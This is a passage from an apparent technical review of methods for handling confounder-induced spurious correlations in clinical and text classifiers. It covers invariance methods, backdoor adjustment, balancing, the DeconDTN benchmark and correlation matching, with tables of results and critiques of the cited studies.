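So a model that could not infer sex from the image should have stayed near 0.72 in the hidden condition, and one that inferred it perfectly should have dropped to about 0.63. The published hidden score is 0.640. If hiding sex had solved the problem, the shown condition would have scored about 0.08 lower than the hidden one. It scored 0.029 higher, and the standard error of the difference was 0.024, which makes a true gap of 0.08 in the hidden condition's favor very unlikely. For eICU, the hidden score of 0.766 is about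 midway between the two extremes of 0.65 and 0.88, which again fits partial leakage.

The agreement is closer than the assumptions would lead us to expect. Models trained on half as many patients probably rank people of the same sex somewhat less well, and may learn a smaller offset than the optimal one. Separate AUROCs for men and women would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't give them.

### How much of each drop the sampling explains

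All of ERM's loss in eICU, 0.113 with the confounder hidden and 0.227 with it shown, appeared when the training data were subsampled. The calculation above suggests that the offset alone could account for nearly all of the loss with the confounder shown, so the smaller training set may have contributed little to it.

In the X-ray data, most of the gap between ERM and the test-only oracle existed before subsampling. ERM trails the oracle by 0.123 on the unmodified data, which is about 60% of the 0.200 gap with sex hidden and 70% of the 0.175 gap with sex shown. Subsampling lowered ERM's score by 0.078 (2.8 standard errors) with sex hidden and by 0.049 (only 1.6 standard errors) with sex shown. The comparison is fairly clean because PadChest's targets are so close to its original prevalence that about 98% of its images remain.

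Whatever differs between PadChest and the American collections, whether equipment, patients, or the way radiologists and software assign labels, lowers the model's performance more than the induced correlation does. Sex doesn't explain the whole gap of 0.200, though someone who looked only at the subsampled X-ray results could easily think so.

### How the invariance methods fared

This table gives the test AUROC of all eight methods before and after subsampling.

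| Method | eICU, unmodified | eICU, hidden | eICU, shown | X-rays, unmodified | X-rays, hidden | X-rays, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.879 | 0.766 | 0.652 | 0.718 | 0.640 | 0.669 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.725 | 0.648 | 0.629 |
| IRM | 0.870 | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.711 | 0.605 | 0.639 |
| VREx | 0.873 | 0.757 | 0.654 | 0.719 | 0.640 | 0.626 |
| RVP | 0.866 | 0.750 | 0.657 | 0.727 | 0.622 | 0.619 |
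| IGA | 0.873 | 0.782 | 0.618 | 0.639 | 0.571 | 0.558 |
| CORAL | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.654 | 0.756 | 0.653 | 0.631 |
| MLDG | 0.876 | 0.756 | 0.656 | 0.600 | 0.590 | 0.567 |

On the unmodified eICU data, ERM performs best by a small margin. For methods with an adjustable invariance penalty, Zhang and colleagues also increased the penalty from near zero, where each method is equivalent to ERM. Test performance was best near ERM and got worse as the penalty grew. Enforcing invariance loses some predictive information, with no benefit when the test region resembles the training regions.

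After subsampling, ERM did worse than the test-only oracle, and no method closed much of the gap. In eICU, the gap was 0.120 with sex hidden and 0.244 with sex shown, while the best improvements over ERM were 0.016 and 0.005. A few models were much fairer than ERM, as measured by the TPR gap, but they were also worse at the task. In the hidden X-ray condition, for example, MLDG halved the TPR gap, to 0.158, but its AUROC was 0.590.

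Selecting models on the validation environment helped ERM slightly in eICU, raising its score to 0.778 with sex hidden and 0.689 with sex shown. It didn't help ERM on the X-rays. With this selection, VREx had the largest advantage over ERM, scoring 0.682 against 0.624 on the X-rays with sex hidden. That difference is 2.3 standard errors, but seven methods, two tasks, two conditions and two ways of selecting models give 56 such comparisons, and a few differences that large would turn up by chance.

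The methods had more room to help in CorrLabel and CorrNoise, the designs that alter records. In the table, β is the average flip rate in training for CorrLabel and the average strength of the noise's link with the outcome in training for CorrNoise, and δ is the spacing between regions. Each "best other" is the highest of seven scores, so it slightly overstates how well the methods did.

| Setting | ERM, selected on training environments | Best other | ERM, selected on validation environment | Best other |
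|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrLabel, β = 0.1 | 0.305 | 0.400 (IGA) | 0.678 | 0.733 (IRM) |
| CorrLabel, β = 0.3 | 0.694 | 0.726 (IGA) | 0.697 | 0.757 (IGA) |
| CorrLabel, β = 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.872 (CORAL) | 0.865 | 0.868 (IRM) |
| CorrNoise, β = 1, δ = 0.5 | 0.388 | 0.440 (CORAL) | 0.446 | 0.596 (IGA) |
| CorrNoise, β = 1, δ = 1 | 0.556 | 0.655 (RVP) | 0.561 | 0.669 (RVP) |
| CorrNoise, β = 2, δ = 0.5 | 0.209 | 0.234 (CORAL) | 0.492 | 0.513 (IGA) |
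| CorrNoise, β = 2, δ = 1 | 0.244 | 0.281 (MLDG) | 0.506 | 0.546 (IGA) |

ERM trained and tested on the original data scores 0.87 to 0.88, so even the best method is far from ignoring the false signal when it is strong. An improvement from 0.305 to 0.400 is large, but the model still ranks patients worse than chance. This may be why Zhang and colleagues describe the same results as "significant performance gains" in the abstract on the conference's website but "limited performance gains" in the paper's abstract.

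In the strongest CorrLabel setting, the data used to select models mattered much more than the choice of method. Selecting among ten ERM models using data from hospitals where the copied label was uninformative raised the AUROC by 0.373, about four times the best gain from a specialized method. Selection data also mattered in the supplementary tests on Colored MNIST, where no method was significantly better than ERM unless the researchers selected models on the test environment itself, which is impossible in practice.

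Spacing the training regions further apart also helped. With β = 1, increasing δ from 0.5 to 1 raised ERM from 0.388 to 0.556. Zhang and colleagues explain that a bigger gap between regions makes a spurious correlation easier to detect, because relying on it then increases the training loss more. But ERM pools the regions without comparing them, so its gain must come from what the pooled data contain. At δ = 1 the three strengths are 0, 1 and 2, so in one region the noise carries no information about the outcome. With β = 2 they are 1, 2 and 3, so the noise is informative in every region, and the same increase in spacing raised ERM only from 0.209 to 0.244. Under selection by validation environment, three of the eight methods got worse.

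### Are these methods incapable of overcoming subsampled correlations?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that domain generalization methods "are not capable of overcoming spurious correlations induced through subsampling". This is fair for the data they tested. Given five repeats and the published standard deviations, the eICU comparison could have detected an improvement of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so a method that closed even a third of the gap to the oracle would have been detectable. The X-ray comparison could have detected only improvements of about 0.05 or more, but the gap there is larger than in the hidden eICU condition.

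It is too strong as a general statement. The five repeats measure variation from data splits, initialization and parameter settings. Each task has only one test region and one confounder, so the repeats can't measure how the results would change with others. There are also only three training environments in eICU and two for the X-rays.

The more serious limitation is that the training environments contain no sign of a reversal. In eICU, men have the higher death rate in all three training regions. GroupDRO minimizes the loss in the worst training region, but sex is informative there too, so minimizing that loss does not lead the model to discard it. Only a method that drops features whose link to the outcome varies in strength could discard sex, and it would have to reject a feature that helps in every training region.

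Subsampling breaks the assumption behind IRM and IGA, which look for a representation that predicts the label in the same way in every environment. No such representation exists here because the overall death rate after sampling ranges from about 15% to 25% across the training regions. Even a representation that discards every input fails, since the best constant prediction differs by region. The sex offset varies more than the overall rate, by 2.2 in log-odds compared with 0.7, so the penalty still discourages the use of sex to some extent, but it also penalizes models that use only signs of illness. Holding the overall prevalence fixed across training environments, as Landeiro and Culotta do between training and testing, would have given the two methods a fairer test.

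The pooled oracle is plain ERM with Southern patients added to the training data. It scored 0.849 with sex hidden and 0.826 with sex shown, improvements of 0.083 and 0.174 over ordinary ERM. Adding this one environment, where the correlation is reversed, improved the score far more than any of the seven special methods, whose largest improvement was 0.016. The added patients also come from the test region, so the oracle's gain is not due to the reversed correlation alone.

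Zhang and colleagues make much the same point in their discussion. They cite theoretical work showing that IRM fails unless the training environments "cover" the space of possible environments, and add that without real diversity in training, existing methods cannot learn truly invariant models. They mention two other possible reasons for the poor results, that IRM provably finds a suboptimal predictor in some artificial settings and that it may need a different amount of data from ERM. They don't claim to know how much either contributes. Given these remarks, their conclusion is about methods trained on a few environments that are all skewed in the same direction.

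Zhang and colleagues also address two earlier papers in which IRM improved fairness. In one, the theoretical link between IRM and fairness holds when the sensitive attribute itself defines the environments. In the hospital experiments, the environments are regions and collections, so a method could satisfy its criterion across regions and still treat men and women differently. The other paper created its correlation by flipping labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues dropped records. Using men and women as the environments would be the more natural test of whether IRM can remove a dependence on sex, but researchers would need to know the confounder in advance and have it recorded for the training data.

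### Later work on the same kind of data

In *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025) also predict deaths in eICU, holding out each of the four regions in turn. They use data from the first 24 hours of the stay and only about 8,000 patients. The average AUROC was 0.852 for ERM and 0.881 for IRM. With the South held out, ERM scored 0.876 and IRM 0.909, whereas in the 2021 experiments on unmodified eICU data, IRM was slightly behind ERM there, at 0.870 against 0.879.

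It is hard to say which result to prefer. Any technique that limits overfitting can help more when the training set is smaller. Duan and colleagues mark only the gains from their own method, a form of worst-case training, as statistically significant, and they describe the improvements from the existing methods as modest.

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger dataset, with 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases on three continents. The tasks are to predict circulatory failure, kidney injury and the blood measurements connected to them. The method penalizes differences between databases in the model's average error, and it improved performance mainly on the databases least like the training data, such as a children's hospital in China. This fits the 2021 finding that the South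 was too similar to the other regions for invariance to help. Both studies use natural shifts, though, so they don't test the claim about subsampled correlations.

Other researchers have also built on the code that Zhang and colleagues released. Compton, Zhang and colleagues based their training software on it for *When More is Less*, which studies how adding a dataset from another source can hurt a model by introducing a spurious correlation.

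## Training methods when the confounder is recorded for training only

Researchers often know the confounder Z for their training records but can't expect to have it when people use the model. Landeiro and Culotta, for example, inferred the sex of the Twitter users in their training data by comparing first names with US Census lists, but they wanted a classifier that would need only a user's posts. Z therefore can't be an ordinary input the way it is in the shown condition, but researchers can still use it during training. Two fairly simple methods are to include Z while fitting the model and then average it out of the predictions, and to balance the training data so that Z no longer predicts the label.

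### Backdoor adjustment

In 2016, Landeiro and Culotta, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, adapted a formula from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. If Z contains a sufficient set of confounders, the effect on Y of setting X to x is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

where do(x) means that someone intervenes to set X. Landeiro and Culotta make no causal claim about text, since using a word doesn't cause a person to have a label. They simply use the right-hand side to make predictions, in four steps:

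1. Add two features to each training record. One equals v if Z=0 and is otherwise 0, and the other equals v if Z=1 and is otherwise 0. The default value of v is 1.
2. Fit a logistic regression to the labels, using the words and the two new features, with an L2 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the squared weights). This estimates P(y|x,z).
3. Count the share of training records with each value of Z. This estimates P(z).
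4. For a new record, calculate the prediction once as if Z were 0 and once as if Z were 1, then average the two using P(z) as the weights.

The best predictor without Z averages the same two predictions but weights them by P(z|x), so it effectively infers Z from the text. Backdoor adjustment uses the same weights for every record.

In the earlier worked example, a test result G matches the label 75% of the time, and the training prevalences are 80% where Z=1 and 20% where Z=0. If G is positive, the probability of a positive label is 12/13, or 0.92, where Z=1 and 3/7, or 0.43, where Z=0, which average to 0.68. If G is negative, the average is 0.32. The adjusted score therefore depends only on G, and both its accuracy and its AUROC are 0.75 whether or not the correlation reverses. Adding an imperfect proxy for Z to the inputs would change nothing, because the proxy adds no information about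 the label once the model has Z. If the proxy were perfect, the model couldn't learn from the training data whether to put the weight on Z or on the proxy.

### How two features can shrink the weights of thousands of words

Landeiro and Culotta use weight undertraining to explain why two extra features can make much difference when real text contains thousands of words, many of them weak proxies for Z. In weight undertraining, a few highly predictive features leave other features with smaller weights than they should have. This is usually a fault, as in an early self-driving system they cite, which relied heavily on a ditch beside the road in its training data and drove poorly where there was no ditch. Backdoor adjustment uses the effect deliberately, adding features for Z so that the words tied to Z are undertrained.

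In one Twitter experiment, the label was whether a user lived in New York or Los Angeles, and 90% of the New Yorkers in training were men. Adjustment only slightly reduced the weights of the words most associated with city, such as "brooklyn" and "freeway", but moved the weights of those most associated with sex, such as "bestie" and "makeup", close to zero. Once the model has the user's sex, "bestie" does little to distinguish the two cities, so a large weight on it would add to the penalty without much reducing the loss.

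However, the penalty may also lead a model to continue encoding Z partly through words. Because it squares the weights, an effect split evenly between 100 words that appear together incurs only a hundredth of the penalty that the same effect would incur on one feature. Raising v counteracts this. A feature with the value 10 needs only a tenth of the weight to change the log-odds by the same amount, so setting v to 10 is equivalent to dividing the penalty on the two Z features by 100.

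On the Twitter data under strong shift, accuracy was low and flat for v below 0.1, then rose by about 15 points and levelled off from v = 10. (The paper defines strong shift as a difference in bias above 1.2, but biases between 0.1 and 0.9 can't differ by more than 0.8, so it presumably means a difference in correlation.)

Landeiro and Culotta also propose a way to choose v automatically. They subsample the training data into many pairs of tuning and validation sets with biases from 0.1 to 0.9, then fit a model to each tuning set for each candidate value of v. They choose the value that maximizes

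mean F1 − (1/λ) × standard deviation of F1

where the mean and standard deviation are over the validation sets. A small λ favours stability across shifts, and a large λ favours average performance. On the Twitter data, the default of λ = 1 selects v = 10, a large enough λ selects 5, and a λ close to zero selects 50. The procedure needs Z only in the training data.

### Averaging over P(Y|Z) or removing it

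Backdoor adjustment averages over the learned P(Y|Z) without removing it. In the worked example, the adjusted probability after a positive G is 0.68, but it should be 0.75 in a population where Z and the label are unrelated and half the labels are positive. With training prevalences of 95% and 5%, the adjusted probability would be 0.56. The adjustment ranks the records correctly in both cases, but its probabilities are too close to one half, and the error grows with the correlation between Z and the label in training.

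In Landeiro and Culotta's model, the averaging step changes the predicted probabilities and which records fall above a threshold, but not the ranking. Their logistic regression has no interactions between words and Z, so a higher weighted sum of the words raises the predictions for both values of Z, and therefore their average. Deleting the two Z features after training and scoring records by their words alone would give the same AUROC. Any improvement in ranking must come from the second step, in which the model learns smaller weights for words associated with Z.

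In a model where the meaning of an input depends on Z, as the meaning of a haemoglobin reading depends on sex, both averaging and the learned prevalences do affect the ranking. A small change in log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other are positive in training, p(1 − p) is about 0.05 for the first group and 0.25 for the second when the evidence is neutral. The interpretation that suits the second group would therefore count about five times as much in the average if the groups are equally large.

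Balancing removes the learned P(Y|Z). If the researcher drops or reweights records until the label is equally common in both groups, the offset between the groups disappears from the data, but dropping records leaves less data to train on. A model trained on a balanced version of the worked example would learn the correct probability of 0.75.

### Controlled tests on tweets and film reviews

Landeiro and Culotta compared backdoor adjustment with balancing and other methods on their 6,000 Twitter users and on 50,000 film reviews. The confounder was sex for the users and the horror genre for the reviews. They averaged results over five random splits for each combination of training and test bias, with both biases ranging from 0.1 to 0.9.

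On the Twitter data, adjustment with v = 10 and balancing were the best methods when the training and test correlations differed by at least 0.6. They were about 15 points more accurate than adjustment with v = 1 and about 20 points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. In one setting, Landeiro and Culotta report an increase in accuracy from 60% to 81%. When the correlation didn't change, adjustment with v = 10 lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points.

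Another method, which the paper calls "sum out", was up to 30 points worse than the best two. It predicts the label and the confounder jointly from the text, then adds up the probabilities for each label. Adding P(y,z|x) over z gives P(y|x), which a model trained without Z already estimates, so more data wouldn't make the method robust, although Landeiro and Culotta suspect that it needs more.

Matching was also about 20 points behind the best two. It pairs each training record with one that has the opposite label and the same value of Z, and trains the model to tell the two apart. The gap is harder to explain here, because the model can't use Z to distinguish two records that have the same value of it.

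On the film reviews, adjustment was again the most robust method, but balancing was about 10 points worse than the others. Landeiro and Culotta attribute this to the small number of horror films. Balancing reduces all four combinations of label and confounder to the size of the smallest. At a bias of 0.1 or 0.9, this keeps 20% of the Twitter training data, where half the users are men, but only 7% of the film data, where about 18% of the reviews are of horror films. Even at a bias of 0.5, where there is nothing to correct, balancing keeps all the Twitter data but only 36% of the film reviews.

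The share of data lost may not be the whole explanation. If half the reviews are positive, the published proportions imply about 1,250 positive reviews of horror films. At a training bias of 0.9, balancing could then keep at most about 560 reviews, even with none set aside for testing. The same calculation for Twitter gives only about 670 users, but each contributes up to 3,200 tweets, so a few hundred users may be enough to learn from. Balancing also had less to gain on the film reviews, where the correlation was weak and the other methods' accuracy stayed between roughly 75% and 81%.

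Across both datasets, Landeiro and Culotta compared adjustment at v = 10 with ordinary logistic regression at 32 sizes of shift. Adjustment was significantly better at 19 of them and significantly worse at 8, and most of those 8 had similar training and test correlations.

The method also depends on accurate records of Z. On a Twitter test set where sex was only weakly correlated with city, adjustment raised the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.82. Much of that gain disappeared as the researchers replaced more of the recorded values of Z with wrong ones. The sex labels in the original data were already guesses based on first names, so the published gains may be slightly too small.

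Adjusting for a variable can also hurt performance. Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether Yelp reviews were positive, with two confounders at once. Adjusting for the type of business improved F1 by up to 20% relative to logistic regression, but adjusting for the reviewer's sex lowered it slightly. A separate classifier could barely identify the reviewer's sex from the text, with an F1 of 0.64. The text therefore contained almost no proxy for sex that the sentiment classifier could use, and adding sex as a feature mainly gave it an irrelevant variable to overfit. It would be sensible to test how well the inputs predict a candidate confounder before adjusting for it.

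### Clinical notes and the direction of shift

Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, tested the method on their clinical notes from the University of Washington and MIMIC-III. In the training data, documented drug abuse was 0.4 times as prevalent in the MIMIC-III notes as in the Washington notes (a ratio of α = 0.4).

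When α was well above 0.4 in testing, adjustment raised the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) by 0.02 to 0.04 with word-presence features. With Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, it raised the AUPRC by 0.04 to 0.06 at the largest shifts. When α was below 0.4, adjustment lowered the AUPRC by 0.01 to 0.02 for both kinds of features.

Ding and colleagues conclude that how useful adjustment is depends on the direction of the shift. This is expected because when α is below 0.4, positive notes are even more concentrated at Washington than in training. The correlation is therefore stronger, and a model that relies on it performs better. In the worked example, if the test prevalences were 95% and 5%, a model given Z would be 95% accurate, while one using only G would still be 75% accurate.

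The extremes of Landeiro and Culotta's curves can't show this effect. Their Twitter correlations lie between −0.8 and 0.8, so a difference of 1 or more between training and test means the correlation has reversed. Someone who expects a correlation to strengthen has a reason not to adjust for it, but in these data, not adjusting loses more if they are wrong than it gains if they are right.

Ding and colleagues also tried v = 1 and v = 100. The results were similar to those for v = 10 but varied more between runs.

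### Does adjustment work with language-model representations?

In a companion study, Ding and colleagues added representations from three sizes of Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They also added a second dataset, labeled for hate speech, whose two sources are a collection of machine-learning test sentences and a white supremacist forum. They left the language models unchanged and trained only a logistic regression on the models' outputs. The table gives the slope of AUPRC against log α at one overall prevalence for each dataset.

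| Representation | Numbers per text | Notes, unadjusted | Notes, adjusted | Hate speech, unadjusted | Hate speech, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word presence | One per word | −0.024 | −0.001 | −0.041 | −0.002 |
| Sentence-BERT | 384 | −0.044 | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.013 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | −0.024 | 0.001 | −0.039 | −0.017 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,120 | −0.022 | 0.003 | −0.038 | −0.015 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | −0.027 | −0.003 | −0.040 | −0.021 |

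Without adjustment, the larger models were no more robust than the smaller ones, and on hate speech no representation was much better than word presence. Adjustment made every slope flatter, and on the clinical notes it left almost no slope for word presence or Llama 2. On hate speech, it removed 95% of the slope for word presence but only about half for the largest Llama model.

The undertraining mechanism may explain this. The study used v = 10 throughout, but whether 10 is large depends on the scale and number of the other inputs. If a language model spreads information about the source over thousands of numbers, the regression can encode the source with little penalty, and a larger v may be needed to prevent it. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the best v varies with the size of the representation. The number of inputs can't be the only factor, since the adjustment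 worked well with word-presence features, which are also numerous.

### The DeconDTN benchmark

The most extensive comparison is the one that Tan and colleagues published with their DeconDTN toolkit in May 2026. The toolkit implements nineteen training methods, and the benchmark compares eighteen of them. In each case the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, so the results may not carry over to current models. They used six datasets:

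| Dataset | Label | Confounder | Records available | Records after subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | Drug abuse | Hospital | 4,405 | 2,162 |
| MIMIC-Location | Death in hospital | Route of admission | 16,282 | 1,697 |
| HateSpeech | Hate speech | Source of the text | 51,847 | 6,996 |
| MIMIC-SubpopBench | Death in hospital | Sex | 25,880 | 3,681 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Whether it mentions Black people | 447,998 | 8,207 |
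| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Fiction or not | 392,702 | 62,120 |

The training prevalences were about 20% and 80%, and the main test set reversed them. For each method and dataset, Tan and colleagues tried 16 random settings, chose the best by its worst-group accuracy on validation data with the training correlation, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. These are the worst-group accuracies on the reversed test sets:

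| Dataset | ERM | Upsampling | Downsampling | LISA | DFR | Best of 13 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| MIMIC-Location | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| HateSpeech | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| MIMIC-SubpopBench | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
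| MultiNLI | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If the groups are the values of Z, as the earlier analysis suggests, a model that predicted from Z alone would score 0.20, and random guessing would score 0.50. ERM scores below 0.50 on three of the six datasets, and on MIMIC-SubpopBench its score is closer to 0.20 than to 0.50.

Downsampling drops records until all four combinations of label Y and confounder Z are equally common. Upsampling keeps every record and reaches the same proportions by weighting each one by P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y,Z). Here, a record from a common combination gets a weight of about 0.6 and one from a rare combination gets 2.5. The other two methods with their own columns, DFR and LISA, also use balancing. DFR trains the network normally, then retrains its last layer on a balanced subset. LISA blends pairs of training records that share a label but differ in Z, or share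 Z but differ in label. Tan and colleagues cite work suggesting that LISA's gains may come from the balancing that results from this pairing. These four methods have the highest average scores on both the three source datasets and the three attribute datasets.

Downsampling did at least as well as upsampling on every dataset, even though it used only about 40% of the training records. A large network can memorize the few records from a rare combination, and giving them more weight doesn't add new ones. Tan and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which simple resampling was also competitive with more complicated methods.

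Balancing the sources alone isn't enough. The toolkit already gives ERM equal numbers of records from each source in every batch, and turning this off left ERM's average worst-group accuracy on the five reported datasets unchanged at 0.50.

### What balancing improves

The supplementary AUPRC results show that downsampling removed most of the false offset between groups but did little to help the model distinguish positives from negatives within a group. On MultiNLI, downsampling raised the AUPRC on the pooled test data from 0.49 to 0.72, but the average of the separate AUPRCs for fiction and other text rose only from 0.67 to 0.69. On HateSpeech, the pooled AUPRC rose from 0.69 to 0.80, while the average within sources fell from 0.73 to 0.71.

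Balancing also can't supply predictive signal that the model never learned. On MIMIC-Location, both forms of balancing improved worst-group accuracy by 0.10, but it was still slightly below chance. Half the test labels are positive, so random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.5, and downsampling reached 0.54. Predicting death from about 1,000 training notes seems to be too hard for any of these methods, and the improvement in accuracy mostly comes from the model no longer relying on a misleading rule.

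### How much the benchmark tells us about the other methods

Tan and colleagues conclude that invariant learning methods improve on ERM only marginally and inconsistently. Their results support this for the versions they tested, but some of those versions were unlikely to succeed.

GroupDRO minimizes the loss in the worst group, and its groups here were based on Z alone. With prevalences of 20% and 80%, a model that relies on Z has about the same training loss at both sources, so neither group has a much higher loss for GroupDRO to reduce. Its average worst-group accuracy was identical to ERM's, at 0.57 on the source datasets and 0.38 on the attribute datasets. Grouping by both label and Z would have separated the records that contradict the correlation, where a model that relies on Z does badly.

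Methods that align the network's representations have a related problem. Tan and colleagues derive that training should aim for independence from Z given the label, but CORAL and MMD, as the paper describes them, align the sources without regard to the label. When 80% of one source is positive and 20% of the other is, a representation with the same distribution in both sources has to discard some genuine evidence about the label. CDANN does account for the label, because it trains the network to keep a second network from identifying the source even when the second network is given the label. On average it did no better than ERM, which is stronger evidence against aligning representations than the CORAL and MMD results are.

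The toolkit also includes backdoor adjustment, but Tan and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because Landeiro and Culotta did not design it for networks in which every layer is trained. In preliminary runs, backdoor adjustment scored 0.39 to ERM's 0.28 on MIMIC-SubpopBench and 0.52 to ERM's 0.83 on SHAC, and it was worse than ERM on three of five datasets. The comparison is somewhat unfair because ERM's settings were tuned, while backdoor adjustment used the defaults. The default penalty on weights is also zero, so the mechanism that makes adjustment work in logistic regression was probably missing. Tan and colleagues still recommend trying backdoor adjustment when a stress test shows high sensitivity to Z.

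### Choosing and monitoring models

Tan and colleagues tested whether ordinary training (ERM) passes through a robust stage before the model learns the shortcut. Throughout training, they measured worst-group accuracy on data with the original correlation and on data with the reversed one. Accuracy was high from the start with the original correlation, but with the reversed correlation it improved slowly or got worse and never came close to that level. Oracle selection, which chooses the best stopping point with full access to the reversed test data, would therefore not have solved the problem.

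This result applies only to the choice of when to stop training, because the researchers had already chosen the other settings on data with the training correlation. In the 2021 hospital experiments, choosing between models trained with different settings helped a great deal in one of the designs that altered records.

Tan and colleagues propose α as an indicator of performance after deployment. Before releasing a model, its developers would subsample test sets with different values of α and fit a line relating worst-group accuracy to α. They could then track α in incoming data and use the line to estimate accuracy. Calculating α requires both the label and Z for at least a sample of new records, so this won't work where Z is unavailable after training. With enough such records, developers could measure accuracy directly, so the line is most useful when they have too few, or when they want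 to estimate in advance how much a plausible shift would reduce accuracy.

The benchmark's design also favours balancing. Tan and colleagues made both labels and both values of Z equally common, so the smallest of the four combinations contained 10% of the training data. If only 18% of the records had Z=1, as with horror films, the same 20% prevalence in that group would leave under 4% of the data in the smallest combination, and downsampling would keep about 14% of the data instead of 40%. Upsampling would keep all the data but have to give the records in that combination about two and a half times their normal weight.

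## Training methods when the confounder is never recorded

Balancing and backdoor adjustment both require the value of Z for every training record, which many datasets don't have. Tweets, for example, rarely come with the author's income or ethnicity, and annotators find both hard to judge. Researchers can instead use a proxy for Z, a second dataset that records Z, or several environments in which Z is distributed differently. Each of these requires assumptions that wouldn't be needed if Z were recorded.

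### Predicting the confounder with a second classifier

Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, train a preliminary classifier on a second dataset that records X and the confounder Z but not the label Y. They then use this classifier to predict Z for the records that have X and Y. The people in the second dataset can be chosen for convenience, such as users who state their ethnicity in their profiles. Finally, they apply backdoor adjustment using the predicted values, which includes Z when fitting the model and averages over it when predicting.

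Errors in the predicted Z weaken the adjustment. When sex is the confounder, wrong predictions make it look less correlated with the label than it is, so the model gives too little weight to the sex features and too much to the words that reveal sex. Statisticians call this attenuation bias. When the researchers deliberately introduced errors into the recorded sex of Twitter users, the standard deviation of the F1 score across shifts rose from 0.028 with no errors to 0.052 with 10% errors and 0.062 with 20%.

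One remedy is to discard records whose predicted Z is uncertain, but requiring 90% confidence removes about half the training data. The other remedy, correlation matching, keeps every record. It first estimates the true correlation r between Y and Z from the correlation r′ between Y and the predicted Z:

r = r′ × √(1 + V_e / V_z)

Here V_e is the variance of the preliminary classifier's errors, estimated by cross-validation on the second dataset, and V_z is the variance of the predicted Z minus V_e. If the two values of Z are equally common and the classifier is wrong for a share e of each, then V_e is e(1 − e), the variance of the predicted Z is 1/4, and the formula simplifies to

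r = r′ / (1 − 2e)

This is exact if, among records with the same Z, the errors are unrelated to the label. For example, with 20% errors, a true correlation of 0.8 is measured as 0.48, and dividing 0.48 by 0.6 recovers the 0.8.

The estimate then serves as the correlational constraint of the title. Landeiro and Culotta look for the assignment of Z that maximizes

average P(zᵢ | xᵢ) − |estimated r − correlation under the assignment|

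They do this by going through the records one at a time and flipping a predicted value whenever that brings the correlation closer to the estimate. (The printed algorithm starts with the most confident predictions, but the text says it flips the likeliest errors first, which would need the opposite order.)

On the Twitter data, this reduced the error in the correlation from as much as 0.4 to at most 0.1. When the true correlation was 0.8, it also raised the F1 score of the predicted sexes from 0.77 to 0.90. Copying the label would also score 0.90, because with a correlation of 0.8 in balanced data, sex matches the label for 90% of users. But copying would be useless for adjustment, since the model couldn't separate Z from Y.

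Subsampling created the test shifts by changing P(Y|Z) while keeping P(Y) and P(Z) fixed. The table gives the standard deviation of F1 across these shifts for predicting a user's city, where lower means more robust.

| F1 of predicted sex | Uncorrected predictions | Discarding uncertain records | Correlation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| 0.702 | 0.068 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
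| 0.645 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| 0.557 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.124 |

With the best preliminary classifier, matching raised F1 by 10 to 15 points at the largest shifts and did about as well as adjustment using the recorded sex. Discarding uncertain records added at most a few points.

Landeiro and Culotta recommend matching only if the F1 for Z is above about 0.65, probably because the correction magnifies any mistake in r′ or e more as predictions get worse. In the simplified formula, the correction multiplies r′ by 1.7 when 20% of predictions are wrong, by 3.3 at 35% and by 10 at 45%.

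Results were weaker on a second task, predicting whether 4,084 Twitter users smoke. When the correlation between smoking and sex didn't change, matching and adjustment using recorded sex were both about 5 points worse than the best alternative.

The assumption about errors is the one I'd expect to fail most often in practice.

 

Both classifiers read the same tweets. If the preliminary classifier treats words typical of New York as signs of a male author, its errors depend on the city, and dividing by 1 − 2e gives the wrong correlation.

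The X-ray task in the 2021 hospital experiments might suit this approach. Sex is so clear from chest X-rays that predictions of it might contain few errors even if no hospital had recorded it.

### Inferring a confounder that no dataset records

The method of Prashant and colleagues works without Z in any dataset. It requires either a proxy S in the training records or inputs from several sources with different P(Z), where only one source has to be labelled. In the second case, the source's identity replaces S. At test time the model receives only X.

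The first training stage splits the link between the inputs and the proxy into two parts:

P(S | x) = Σ_z P(S | z) × P(z | x)

A neural network estimates P(z|x), and a table of probabilities represents P(S|z). Many combinations of network and table can fit the same data, so Prashant and colleagues add three assumptions:

- Once Z is known, S carries no further information about X.
- The rows of the table are linearly independent, so S has at least as many values as Z.
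- For every value of Z, some input makes that value more likely than not, with a probability of at least η.

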